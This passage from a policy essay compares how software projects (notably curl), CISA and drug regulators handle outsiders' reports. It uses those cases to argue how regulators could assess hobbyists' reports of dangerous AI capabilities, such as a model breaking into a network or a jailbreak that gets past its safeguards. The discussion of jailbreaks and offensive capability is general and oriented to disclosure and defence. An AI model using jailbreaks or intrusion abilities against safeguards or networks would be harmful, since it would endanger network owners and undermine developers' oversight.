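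Hobbyists may also be unable to tell whether a model's answers are right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that plausible but wrong answers often hindered novices more than refusals did, because they made novices more confident while wasting their effort. If a company used such answers as a safeguard, a hobbyist could sincerely report a dangerous ability when the model had given useless advice. A hobbyist who reports only that a model answered a kind of question it should refuse makes a narrower claim, which the company can check without anyone else seeing the answer.

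Secrecy protects the public but makes evidence harder to judge. Gopal and colleagues withheld their detailed chat logs and considered requests for them case by case. Commenting on 1a3orn's essay, a SecureBio employee argued that biosecurity researchers often have evidence too dangerous to share. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws based on secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach" in their reasoning, funding and freedom from bias. A regulator can meet both concerns by having cleared specialists read the logs privately, much as software companies receive confidential reports of security flaws.

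If those specialists found the answers accurate, the regulator would have good reason to ask the company for its own results and to order a controlled study. But it would not yet know whether the model had helped anyone more than a search engine would have.

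## Software vulnerabilities: accepting reports from anyone

Software developers have accepted evidence from strangers for decades. Most of it concerns vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as reading private files. If a developer ignores a report because a hobbyist sent it, the flaw remains, and a criminal may find it next. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the free program curl, applies the same reasoning to flaws that people find with AI, arguing in *ignore the slop* (2026) that pretending they don't exist would betray curl's users.

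Developers and finders also had to agree on when to publish. Publishing a flaw at once told criminals about it before anyone had repaired it, but keeping it quiet gave the company little reason to hurry. Much of the industry settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and the details become public once a repair is ready. Some developers also pay for reports. As Stenberg explains in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), finding flaws by hand took so much time and energy that projects offered rewards, called bug bounties, to persuade people to look.

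### From a private report to a public warning

Suppose the hobbyist's model broke into the test network through an unknown flaw in curl, software that transfers data over the internet. Stenberg roughly estimates that curl has 30 billion installations worldwide. The hobbyist could report the flaw using the procedure Stenberg (2025) described in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

The hobbyist would first file a report on HackerOne, a website for such reports, where only the hobbyist and curl's security team could read it. In September 2025 the team had seven members and on average sent a first reply within an hour. A good report includes a proof of concept, which is code that triggers the flaw. The team runs the code, asks questions and decides whether the flaw is real, which can take hours or several days. It dismisses most reports. Some describe ordinary bugs, mistakes that don't help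 an attacker, and the team moves those to a public list.

If the flaw is real, the team and the hobbyist work out what an attacker would need to exploit it and what the attacker would gain. They rate its severity as low, medium, high or critical. Many organisations use a numerical formula called CVSS for this step, but curl's team doesn't trust it. The team also gives the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

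The team then writes a fix. If the flaw is minor, the team publishes the fix without mentioning security. If the flaw is serious, the team waits to publish the fix until about 48 hours before the next release, so that attackers have little time to study it. About a week before the release, the team warns the makers of open-source operating systems. On release day it publishes a full explanation, credits the hobbyist and makes the original report public. Releases normally come every eight weeks, which limits how long a flaw stays secret.

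In October 2026, curl used the faster version of this procedure for a high-severity flaw, only its third since 2021. A week before the fix was ready, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) gave the flaw's identifier, its severity and the date of an early release, while the other details stayed secret until that date. This let users plan an urgent update without giving attackers much useful information.

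The hobbyist's identity matters little in this process, because the team can run the proof of concept itself. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* promises that a human will acknowledge each report and that the team will explain any rejection. Since curl publishes closed reports, other people can check whether a rejection was fair. By contrast, the EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services have no duty to read a hobbyist's report about what a model can do.

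### The US catalogue of exploited flaws

A CVE identifier does not oblige anyone to fix the flaw. For US federal agencies, the duty to fix flaws has come largely from a second list, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: the flaw must have a CVE identifier, there must be "reliable evidence" that someone has used it in a real attack, and there must be a clear remedy, such as an update.

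Anyone may email CISA evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw missing from the catalogue. A proof of concept is not enough, because it shows only what an attacker could do. A real attack can count even if it fails. For example, if a criminal runs malicious code on a honeypot, a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract attackers, CISA treats that as exploitation even though the criminal gains nothing. A hobbyist's demonstration could therefore earn a flaw a CVE identifier but not a place in the catalogue.

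Outsiders can't always check CISA's decisions. SecurityWeek reported that some listed flaws appeared to have no public record of an attack, although CISA said attackers had exploited all of them.

Until 2026, a listing gave agencies two weeks to fix a recent flaw and six months to fix an older one, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). In June, a new directive from CISA (2026) made the deadline depend on four facts: whether attackers have exploited the flaw, whether they can reach the affected system from the internet, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total or partial control. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists all 16 combinations in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. Six of them show how the rule works.

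| In the catalogue? | System exposed to the internet? | Attack can be automated? | Attacker's control | Deadline for repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Total | At the next scheduled upgrade |

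The second row matters most for AI. If a flaw would let attackers automatically take over an exposed system, an agency may have only three days to repair it, even if CISA has not listed it as exploited. Evidence of what a flaw makes possible can therefore create a duty almost as urgent as evidence of an attack would. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury, so it does not cover evidence that harm is merely possible.

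Such short deadlines are practical only if they apply to few flaws. When CISA analysed one large agency, about 1% of the flaws on its systems fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Even so, the law firm Wiley calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Wiley adds that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws without a patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed.

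Listing a flaw also doesn't guarantee that it gets repaired. Tenable cites a finding that organisations fully repaired only 26% of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Many of those organisations had no legal duty to act, so the figure is weak evidence of how well federal agencies comply.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents affecting connected products sold in the EU, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Organisations that support open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help to develop such products. Before this, companies mostly disclosed vulnerabilities voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

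Reports go through one platform to national response teams. The European Commission explains that, in exceptional cases, a team that receives a report may delay passing it to the others on cybersecurity grounds. Under the Act, the hobbyist's proof that criminals were already using a flaw could create a duty to report it, but proof only that the flaw exists would not.

### How curl's bounty broke down

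The curl project's bug bounty accepted reports from anyone, and most did not describe real vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* lists 477 reports since the bounty began, of which 73, or 15.4%, described real vulnerabilities. Researchers had earned $84,260 by then. By September 2025, the project had received almost 600 reports.

A success rate of 15% was high enough to justify reading every report. Under the rule given earlier for comparing losses, a report with a 15% chance of being right is worth checking if the loss from ignoring a real flaw is at least six times the loss from checking a false one. For a flaw in software with billions of installations, the ratio could easily be far higher.

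AI then made false reports much quicker to write but no quicker to check. The reward for a low-severity flaw was about $500. If a false report had a 1% chance of fooling the team, it would earn its sender about $5 on average. Few people would spend a day writing a report for $5, but a chatbot can produce one in a minute. In one example from Stenberg's slides, the function blamed for the flaw did not exist, the crash did not happen and the record of the debugging session was made up. Maintainers still had to read such reports closely enough to reject them, and Stenberg describes the burnout of saying "This isn't real" many times a day.

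On 1 February 2026, curl ended the bounty and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where developers share code. Reports became less frequent, but some were still false, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. The move did not work well, and two weeks later, in *curl security reporting moves back to Hackerone* (2026), Stenberg announced a return to HackerOne, still without payments.

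The reports that followed were much better. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's account that April, the number of reports doubled while the confirmed share returned to about 15–16%. Nearly every report showed signs of AI. Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when someone asked what curl had done to improve the quality.

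That explanation is plausible, because maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend in an informal poll. But ending the payments may also have driven away people who sent worthless reports for money. The bounty ended within a few weeks of the tools improving, so curl's figures cannot separate the two effects. They do show that a surge of bad reports can be temporary, which gives a regulator reason to limit or filter reports for a while rather than permanently refuse them from outsiders.

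### Too many good reports

The better reports were harder to handle, because a convincing report takes hours or days to assess. In June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July, so that its maintainers could rest. Anyone who found a dangerous flaw in curl that month had to wait until 3 August to report it, which shows that overload can exclude good evidence as completely as a rule against outsiders.

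The team's workload rose again in the autumn. By 9 October, it had a record 24 confirmed curl flaws waiting for a single release, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 9, 2026*. Later that month, it received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. A year earlier, it had received three or four a week. If each report takes four hours to assess, ten would take five people a full working day.

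The rule for comparing losses treats each report separately, so it needs adjusting when reports arrive faster than people can check them. Time spent on one report is then unavailable for another that may be more serious. The regulator therefore has to rank reports by likely harm as well as decide whether each one deserves attention.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled reports of low or medium severity in public and kept only high and critical ones private (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). More than 90% of recent submissions had fallen below "high". Anyone may now comment on a minor report while the team assesses it, or dispute the team's verdict (Stenberg, *Scrutinize our assessments*, 2026). This spreads the work and exposes the maintainers' mistakes, but it can also show attackers a minor flaw before anyone has fixed it. A regulator could not safely publish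 the logs of a serious attack in the same way.

Many reports are duplicates because several people run the same tools and find the same flaw. Matching reports about an AI model should likewise count for less if the testers all used the same scaffold.

Different tools can find different flaws, however. Anthropic had initially withheld its model Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding flaws, but *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that a scan of curl led to one confirmed vulnerability. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more and that OpenAI's tool, Codex Security, also listed none. A smaller company, AISLE, then ran its own system. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), it found six flaws that received CVE identifiers. AISLE sells that system and chose a flattering comparison,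 but curl assigns the identifiers for its own flaws, so the count did not depend on AISLE's judgement. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that no flaws remain, even when two leading developers' tools agree.

### What one large scan found

On 5 November, curl received its largest single batch of AI findings, after joining a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source software. The service's email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg gives the team's verdicts on the 45. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

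The scan therefore found real problems in 41 of 45 cases but badly overstated their severity. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received turned out to describe ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. Part of the difference is because curl had recently raised its standard for calling a flaw a vulnerability.

Reports about AI capabilities could go wrong in the same way. A hobbyist might prove that a model broke into a network but wrongly conclude that this crosses a legal threshold. A regulator should judge the two claims separately, because an exaggerated conclusion doesn't make the result false.

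Repairs took longer than discovery. The team still had 11 of the reported bugs to deal with thirteen days after the email. Many of the findings came with a proposed patch, but people usually had to analyse the long report and write the repair themselves. A large AI developer can scan thousands of projects, while each project has only its own maintainers to check the results. Whoever sends findings in bulk should therefore help pay for assessing and repairing them, or send the most serious ones first.

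### A reporting system for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 34 specialists in AI, security, law and policy, proposes a similar system for AI. It argues that reporting of AI flaws lags far behind reporting in software security. Researchers often do not know what to report or to whom, and some fear legal action, so they may stay silent or tell only one company about a flaw that affects several.

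The first part of the proposal in Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* is a standard AI flaw report. It would identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy the flaw violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answers appear.

This form would suit someone who found that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but it would need changes for a capability report. The hobbyist's break-in may not violate any policy, and a low frequency is less reassuring for hacking than for bad advice, because an attacker can keep trying. The form would also have to ask for the scaffold and the full logs, as the checklist for evaluators does.

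The second part is legal protection. Anyone can download curl's code and attack a copy at home without asking permission, but testing a commercial AI model usually requires an account, whose terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection. Longpre and Appel want companies to publish rules of engagement, which tell testers what they may do, and to promise a safe harbour, meaning no legal action without evidence that the tester broke those rules. This favours testers because they would not have to prove their good faith first.

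A company's promise not to sue waives only the company's own right to sue. It does not bind prosecutors or protect a hobbyist whose model attacks somebody else's network, and it does not stop the company from closing the hobbyist's account. The rules of engagement should therefore also protect the hobbyist's access, at least until the company has finished investigating the report.

The third part is a programme at each company for receiving reports, modelled on bug bounties. Testers could report anonymously and follow the company's progress, which a plain email address makes difficult. Companies often limit their AI bounties to security flaws, but Longpre and Appel want these programmes to cover safety flaws too. Curl's experience suggests that companies should be careful about what they pay for. A company could safely pay for findings that it can check automatically, such as a secret string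 from a protected test machine. If it paid for any alarming conversation with a chatbot, it might get a flood of reports like the one curl received.

Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone it affected, including model developers, app makers and government agencies, and would decide how long to wait before publishing. This is useful because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's. The same may be true of abilities. If a hobbyist reports that one model can break into a defended network with a public scaffold, a regulator should want to know whether rival models can too, and the hobbyist may not be able to afford to test them all.

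Companies and governments have adopted only parts of this plan. As described earlier, a few reporting systems accept reports of hazards, OpenAI has promised to review safeguards that appear to be failing, and California takes incident reports from the public. None of these channels would pass a capability report to every company whose models might have the same capability.

### Abilities that nobody can patch

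Among reports about AI, those of failed safeguards are the most like reports of software vulnerabilities. If a hobbyist finds a jailbreak, a way to make a model give answers it should refuse, the company can reproduce it, block it and then publish the details. This procedure is harder to apply to a dangerous ability, because the company may be unable to fix it and outsiders may be unable to reproduce it.

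Old versions of curl remain available, so another person can run the same code years later and see the same flaw. But a company may change or withdraw the model behind its website without notice. A tester who then fails to repeat a hobbyist's result cannot tell whether the result was wrong or the model has changed. The tester may also fail by chance. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, a tester who makes 200 attempts has about a 37% chance of seeing no success, and needs about 600 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. Regulators could reduce the problem of changing models by requiring companies to keep a copy of each released model while a report about it is open.

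A bigger difficulty is that a dangerous AI capability is harder to fix than a software flaw. When curl's maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the new version is safe from it, and the program still works. But a model's ability to break into networks may be inseparable from its ability to find and fix weaknesses in them. The company can make the model refuse such requests, monitor users or limit access, but the ability usually remains, and another jailbreak may expose it again. If the company has published the weights, it can't recall the copies, and other people may remove the safeguards cheaply, as they did before the 2023 hackathon.

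A catalogue of dangerous AI abilities could not simply copy CISA's third condition, that a clear remedy must exist. The condition makes sense for federal agencies, because ordering them to install an update that does not exist would achieve nothing. But it would exclude the AI abilities that are hardest to control. Instead of a repair, a listing would have to lead to a response such as a formal test, tighter limits on who may use the model, or a warning to the people it could be used against.

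Delayed publication also needs a different end point for AI abilities. In software, the secrecy normally ends when the repair is ready. If an ability has no repair, a company could use the same rule to keep it secret forever. A fixed deadline would prevent that. The regulator could also announce that the ability exists separately from publishing the method, as curl did in October 2026 when it announced a serious flaw a week before explaining it. A hospital needs to know that a model on public sale can break into a network like its own, so that it can strengthen its defences, but it doesn't need the hobbyist's prompts.

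## Drug safety: patient reports and the ranitidine petition

Drug regulators have relied for decades on unverified accounts of possible side effects from patients, doctors and drug companies. They call these spontaneous reports, because people send them on their own initiative and not as part of a study. Regulators use them even though they cannot safely give a patient the same pill again to see whether her liver fails a second time, the way a software maintainer can run a hobbyist's code to see whether a flaw is real. One report rarely proves that a drug caused harm, so regulators make several checks before acting on one.

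### From a patient's report to a warning

In the United States, patients and health professionals can report suspected drug reactions online or by fax through MedWatch, a programme of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA reminded them of this in its announcements about the heartburn drug ranitidine. For example, a woman whose vision blurs three days after she starts a new blood-pressure drug can report the drug, the reaction and the dates without having to prove that the drug was responsible. The agency then adds her report to a database of millions of reports.

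After reports are collected, staff and software look for signals, which are patterns in the database such as an unusual number of reports linking one drug to blurred vision. Sometimes a single striking report is enough to count as a signal. Like the "reason to suspect" behind an EU alert, a signal is only a reason to check further. This stage is called signal detection.

During validation, staff read the reports behind the signal. They remove duplicates, since a patient and her doctor may both report the same reaction. They also check whether the label already mentions the reaction and whether another illness or medicine could explain it. A report is especially informative if the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when she resumed it.

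Assessment then adds evidence from outside the database, including clinical trials, studies of medical records and laboratory work on how the drug acts. The regulator decides what to do only after this assessment. It may do nothing, add a warning to the label, require a study or seek the drug's removal.

### Counting reports

The simplest tool for signal detection is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all other drugs.

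| | Reports that mention the reaction | Reports that do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The formula is [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]. Here the reaction appears in 2% of the reports on the drug and 0.5% of the reports on other drugs, so the ratio is 4. If the drug were typical, about five of its 1,000 reports would mention the reaction, instead of 20.

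A common set of screening criteria, which Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance. In this example it is about 41, and the drug easily meets all three criteria. Some regulators instead check whether the lower end of the ratio's 95% interval is above 1. Here the interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.2.

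A ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug makes the reaction four times as likely. The totals in the table count reports, not patients, so the ratio would be the same whether ten thousand people had taken the drug or ten million. It also changes when people's reporting habits change, even if nobody's risk does. If a news story about the reaction prompted 40 more patients to report old cases, the count would rise to 60 of 1,040 and the ratio to about 11.5. If the story were about headaches instead and prompted 1,000 headache reports, the ratio for the original reaction would fall to 2.

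Regulators accept such a crude measure because it is cheap and later stages can correct it. Lester and colleagues (2013) studied the safety changes that the FDA made to drug labels in 2010 and found that spontaneous reports were the most common source of evidence, contributing to about half of the changes. Almost no report leads to a new warning on its own, but without these reports the FDA would have learned of many of the problems later or not at all.

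Patients' reports of drug reactions contain information that doctors' reports often leave out. Avery and colleagues (2011) compared the two in Britain's Yellow Card scheme and found that patients described their symptoms in more detail and said more about how the reactions had affected their lives. Patients also reported different drugs and reactions, so combining the two groups' reports produced signals that doctors' reports alone would not have produced.

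Calculating the same ratio for AI models would be a poor use of the reports. If a model were popular with security researchers, a large share of its reports would concern hacking, even if a rival model were better at it. Regulators also need the ratio less, because they can replicate claims about AI without injuring anyone. Counting reports is mainly useful for deciding which claims to test first.

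### When a few reports matter

A company may dismiss a handful of reports as not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain them. The US Supreme Court rejected this as a general defence in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its revenue. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. Investors later sued, alleging that Matrixx had kept quiet about these cases while predicting strong growth. Matrixx replied that it had not needed to tell investors about the reports because there were too few to be statistically significant.

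The Court unanimously let the lawsuit go ahead. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might care about it too. The FDA had acted on such evidence in 2009, when it told people to stop using certain versions of Zicam. But the Court also held that the mere existence of reports is not enough, and that judges have to consider the reports' source, content and context.

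The decision was about what a company must tell its investors, and the Court did not find that Zicam had damaged anyone's sense of smell. Its reasoning is still a good answer to an AI company that dismisses the hobbyist because one success in 200 attempts is too few to count. The hobbyist has a better case than the Zicam patients did, because a cold can take away a person's sense of smell on its own, while a model does not break into a well-defended network by coincidence.

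### Deaths after vaccination

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), accepts reports from anyone, and those reports have exposed dangers. In July 1999, after 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants who had received a new rotavirus vaccine, the CDC recommended that doctors suspend its use. Further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

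Reports of deaths are harder to interpret, because some people will die of other causes soon after any vaccination. If one child in 10,000 dies each year and a million children receive a harmless vaccine, about eight of them will die within 30 days of receiving it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US vaccination providers had to report deaths after vaccination whatever they thought the cause was, so VAERS was bound to contain many coincidental deaths.

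In November 2025, Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA's vaccine centre, told staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children. He said the figure came from a staff review of 96 deaths reported to VAERS between 2021 and 2024, and he used it to argue for stricter rules on vaccines in general. He did not include the children's medical histories in the memo or explain how the reviewers had ruled out other causes. Twelve former FDA commissioners objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that agency staff had previously reached different conclusions from the same reports, and that Prasad had not explained the change.

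Prasad's claim rested on an assessment of the reports, not just a count, and some of the deaths may have been due to the vaccines. But readers of the memo had no way to check that assessment, and only an assessment can turn a report of a death after vaccination into evidence that the vaccine caused it. Prasad was therefore asking people to accept a change in national policy on trust. An AI regulator would be doing the same if it announced that ten of 96 reports about a model were genuine without explaining how it had tested them.

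### The ranitidine petition

Spontaneous reports work best for sudden, unusual reactions and poorly for a small increase in a common disease that takes years to develop, because a man with bladder cancer has little reason to suspect the heartburn tablets he took a decade earlier. Valisure (2019) gave this explanation for how the FDA's reporting system could have missed a contaminant in ranitidine (Zantac). The amounts Valisure had measured were too low to make anyone ill immediately.

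Valisure was an online pharmacy whose laboratory tested every batch of medicine it sold. It says in *Valisure Detects NDMA in Ranitidine* that it first told the FDA about the NDMA it had found in June 2019. It then filed a citizen petition, which the FDA (2020) recorded receiving on 13 September 2019. Anyone may file such a petition, and the FDA must answer it, although the agency may at first reply only that it needs more time.

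The contaminant was N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in humans. The FDA's limit for NDMA in a medicine is 96 nanograms (billionths of a gram) a day. Valisure reported more than 3 million nanograms in a single tablet and asked the FDA to have all ranitidine recalled.

Valisure had used a method that the FDA had published for testing a group of blood-pressure drugs. The method heats the sample to 130 °C for 15 minutes. Unlike those drugs, ranitidine forms NDMA when heated, so the test created most of the NDMA it measured. Valisure suspected this and ran more tests at body temperature, some with sodium nitrite, a salt used to preserve meat.

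| Tester | Conditions | NDMA per tablet or dose | Multiple of the daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valisure | Heated to 130 °C | 2,444,046 to 3,267,968 ng | About 25,000 to 34,000 |
| Valisure | 37 °C, simulated stomach fluid, no nitrite | None detected | Unknown |
| Valisure | 37 °C, stomach fluid, medium nitrite | 23,600 ng | About 250 |
| Valisure | 37 °C, stomach fluid, high nitrite | 304,500 ng | About 3,200 |
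| FDA | No elevated heat | Less than 10 to 860 ng | Up to about 9 |

The FDA's *Laboratory Tests* lists results for many companies' products. Nine of its 14 ranitidine entries included at least one sample above the NDMA limit. The highest figure was about 1/3,800 of Valisure's highest. The FDA also found that simulated stomach fluid produced no additional NDMA. According to the federal judge who later reviewed the evidence, an expert for the patients suing the drug's makers conceded that Valisure's highest dose of nitrite was close to a lethal dose for a person.

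The body-temperature test in the second row of the table could have missed tablets that exceeded the FDA's daily limit for NDMA, because Valisure's method could not detect less than 100 nanograms, which is slightly above that limit. If Valisure had run only this test, it might have reported nothing, even though many ranitidine products on sale contained too much NDMA.

Valisure included these unfavourable results in its petition, so a careful reader could have seen from the petition alone that the three-million figure depended on heat. The FDA requires petitioners to certify that they have included any information they know of that weakens their case. AI regulators could easily copy this rule by asking anyone who reports a dangerous ability in a model to certify that they have included their failed attempts and any hints they gave the model.

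### Two laboratories with the same mistake

Valisure also relied on an earlier Stanford University study, in which researchers gave Zantac to healthy volunteers and reported that the NDMA in the volunteers' urine rose from 110 to 47,600 nanograms over 24 hours. The Stanford equipment had created NDMA during the test, as Valisure's had, and the researchers later retracted their study (Rosenberg, in *Omnibus Order on All Pending Daubert Motions and Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion*). The study had seemed to be strong support because it came from a different team using a different kind of sample.

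The FDA checked Valisure's claim with a different method, one that did not heat the samples. If it had repeated the original test, it would probably have found millions of nanograms of NDMA too, and so replicated a false result. On 2 October 2019, the FDA announced that Valisure's method was unsuitable for ranitidine, and that its own early tests had found unacceptable levels of NDMA in some samples.

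A regulator checking the hobbyist's break-in would need both kinds of test. Repeating it on the hobbyist's own network would confirm that it happened as described. But if the hobbyist had accidentally left a password in a file the model could read, every repeat would succeed because of that password. Testing the model on a second network, built by someone else, would reveal the mistake.

### Acting before the cause was clear

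The FDA did not wait to settle how much NDMA ranitidine contained before it did anything. Its response became stricter as the evidence improved.

| Date | What the FDA knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2019 | Some ranitidine contained NDMA | Alerted the public |
| By 2 October | Some early samples were over the limit | Asked manufacturers to test their products and send samples |
| 1 November | Many products were under the limit, but others exceeded it | Asked companies to recall products over the limit |
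| 4 December | The cause was still unclear | Asked companies to test every lot before selling it |
| 1 April 2020 | NDMA increased with age and heat | Asked companies to withdraw all ranitidine |

The FDA's first alert, *Zantac (ranitidine)* (2019), described the NDMA levels as "low" and didn't tell patients to stop taking the drug. Several companies acted before they were required to. Sandoz recalled its capsules on 23 September and Apotex recalled its tablets about two days later, before the FDA had published any measurements. By November, American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Issues Statement on New Testing Results in Ranitidine Drugs* reported the FDA's view that levels were much lower than "some third-party scientists first claimed" but sometimes still unacceptable.

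In January 2020, a second private laboratory, Emery Pharma (2020), petitioned the FDA with a preliminary study suggesting that ranitidine was unstable and produced significant amounts of NDMA at high temperatures. Unlike Valisure's claim, which was about tablets in a laboratory oven, this one was about what might happen to them in a hot lorry or bathroom cabinet. The FDA ran its own tests and found that NDMA increased even in normal storage, and increased significantly at temperatures the tablets might be exposed to on their way to patients.

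When it asked for the withdrawal, the agency credited "third-party laboratories" with prompting this work (FDA). Janet Woodcock, who directed its drug centre, acknowledged that many samples had been acceptable. But the FDA could not know how long or at what temperature people had stored a particular packet. A tablet that passed a test at the factory might no longer pass by the time a patient took it.

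Withdrawing ranitidine also did little harm to patients, because most could switch to another drug. The FDA had found no NDMA in five other heartburn medicines, including famotidine and omeprazole. By the rule given earlier for comparing losses, regulators can act on weaker evidence when acting on a false claim would do little harm. The decision would have been much harder if ranitidine had been the only treatment for a deadly disease. Similarly, withdrawing an AI model that hospitals depend on would be a harder decision than withdrawing one with several close substitutes.

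Valisure was badly wrong about the amount of NDMA but largely right that ranitidine was unstable. An agency that rejected any report in which it found a serious error would have left the drug on sale.

### What the courts required

Patients with cancer began suing ranitidine's manufacturers at about the time Valisure filed its petition. They had to prove general causation, that ranitidine can cause the cancers in question. Each patient would then have had to prove specific causation, that ranitidine had caused their own cancer.

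Both steps depend on expert witnesses, and American courts are stricter about experts than about most other evidence. Ordinary evidence is relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more or less probable. The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also require an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The judge decides whether to admit the opinion, and may ask whether other people can test the method, whether experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and whether scientists generally accept it. The side offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the standard.

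In December 2022, Judge Robin Rosenberg, who oversaw the federal cases, excluded all the plaintiffs' experts on causation and ruled for the manufacturers. By then the plaintiffs had stopped relying on Valisure's measurements and had hired Emery Pharma's chemist, Ron Najafi, to make new ones. His results were far higher than any government laboratory's. Rosenberg found his methods unreliable and concluded that ranitidine contained, on average, about the FDA's daily limit of NDMA or slightly more.

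Better studies had also appeared since the withdrawal. FDA scientists gave ranitidine to volunteers and found no evidence that it turned into NDMA in the body. None of the new studies of ranitidine users concluded that the drug caused cancer, and most found no association. The plaintiffs' experts relied mainly on research into other sources of NDMA, such as processed meat and the air in rubber factories. Rosenberg objected that these contain other carcinogens, and that breathing factory fumes is very different from swallowing a tablet.

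Nearly 75,000 people also sued in the state courts of Delaware, where a trial judge ruled in May 2024 that their experts could testify. She reasoned that the rules favoured admitting expert evidence and that the manufacturers' objections concerned its weight, which a jury could decide. The state's Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *In re: Zantac (Ranitidine) Litigation* (LeGrow, 2025). It held that the rules do not presume in favour of admitting expert evidence, and that a judge cannot leave doubts about the reliability of experts' methods to the jury. The experts also needed a reliable way to draw conclusions about ranitidine from studies of NDMA, because it was not enough to show that NDMA was dangerous and that ranitidine contained some.

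In April 2026 the trial court, the Delaware Superior Court, ruled for the manufacturers (*Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reported that the ruling covered all 80,000 cases then before the court. Boehringer Ingelheim, one of the companies that had sold Zantac, said plaintiffs had also failed to prove their case against it in nine jury trials (Bloomberg Government, *Zantac Suits Tossed by Delaware Judge for Flawed Cancer Link*). Lawyers were still fighting over cases in Philadelphia that November (O'Brien, *Phila. judge declares recusal issue over in Zantac cases*, 2026).

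GSK, which developed ranitidine, agreed in October 2024 to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 state cases, or at most about $27,500 a case on average, without admitting liability (GSK's *Statement* (2024)). Companies may settle to avoid the cost of trials or the risk of one very large verdict, so the payment is weak evidence that ranitidine caused cancer.

### Why a withdrawal needs less proof

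One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that the FDA's 96-nanogram limit helped show that NDMA causes cancer in the real world. Rosenberg rejected this because regulators set limits to protect the public, with a generous safety margin, and will remove a drug on less evidence than a court needs to hold a company liable.

Some arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. The FDA estimates that taking 96 nanograms of NDMA every day for 70 years would cause cancer in 1 of every 100,000 people. If the risk rises in proportion to the dose, the worst sample the FDA tested would cause about nine cancers among 100,000 people who took it daily for that long. Suppose 2,000 of those people would have developed the same kinds of cancer anyway.

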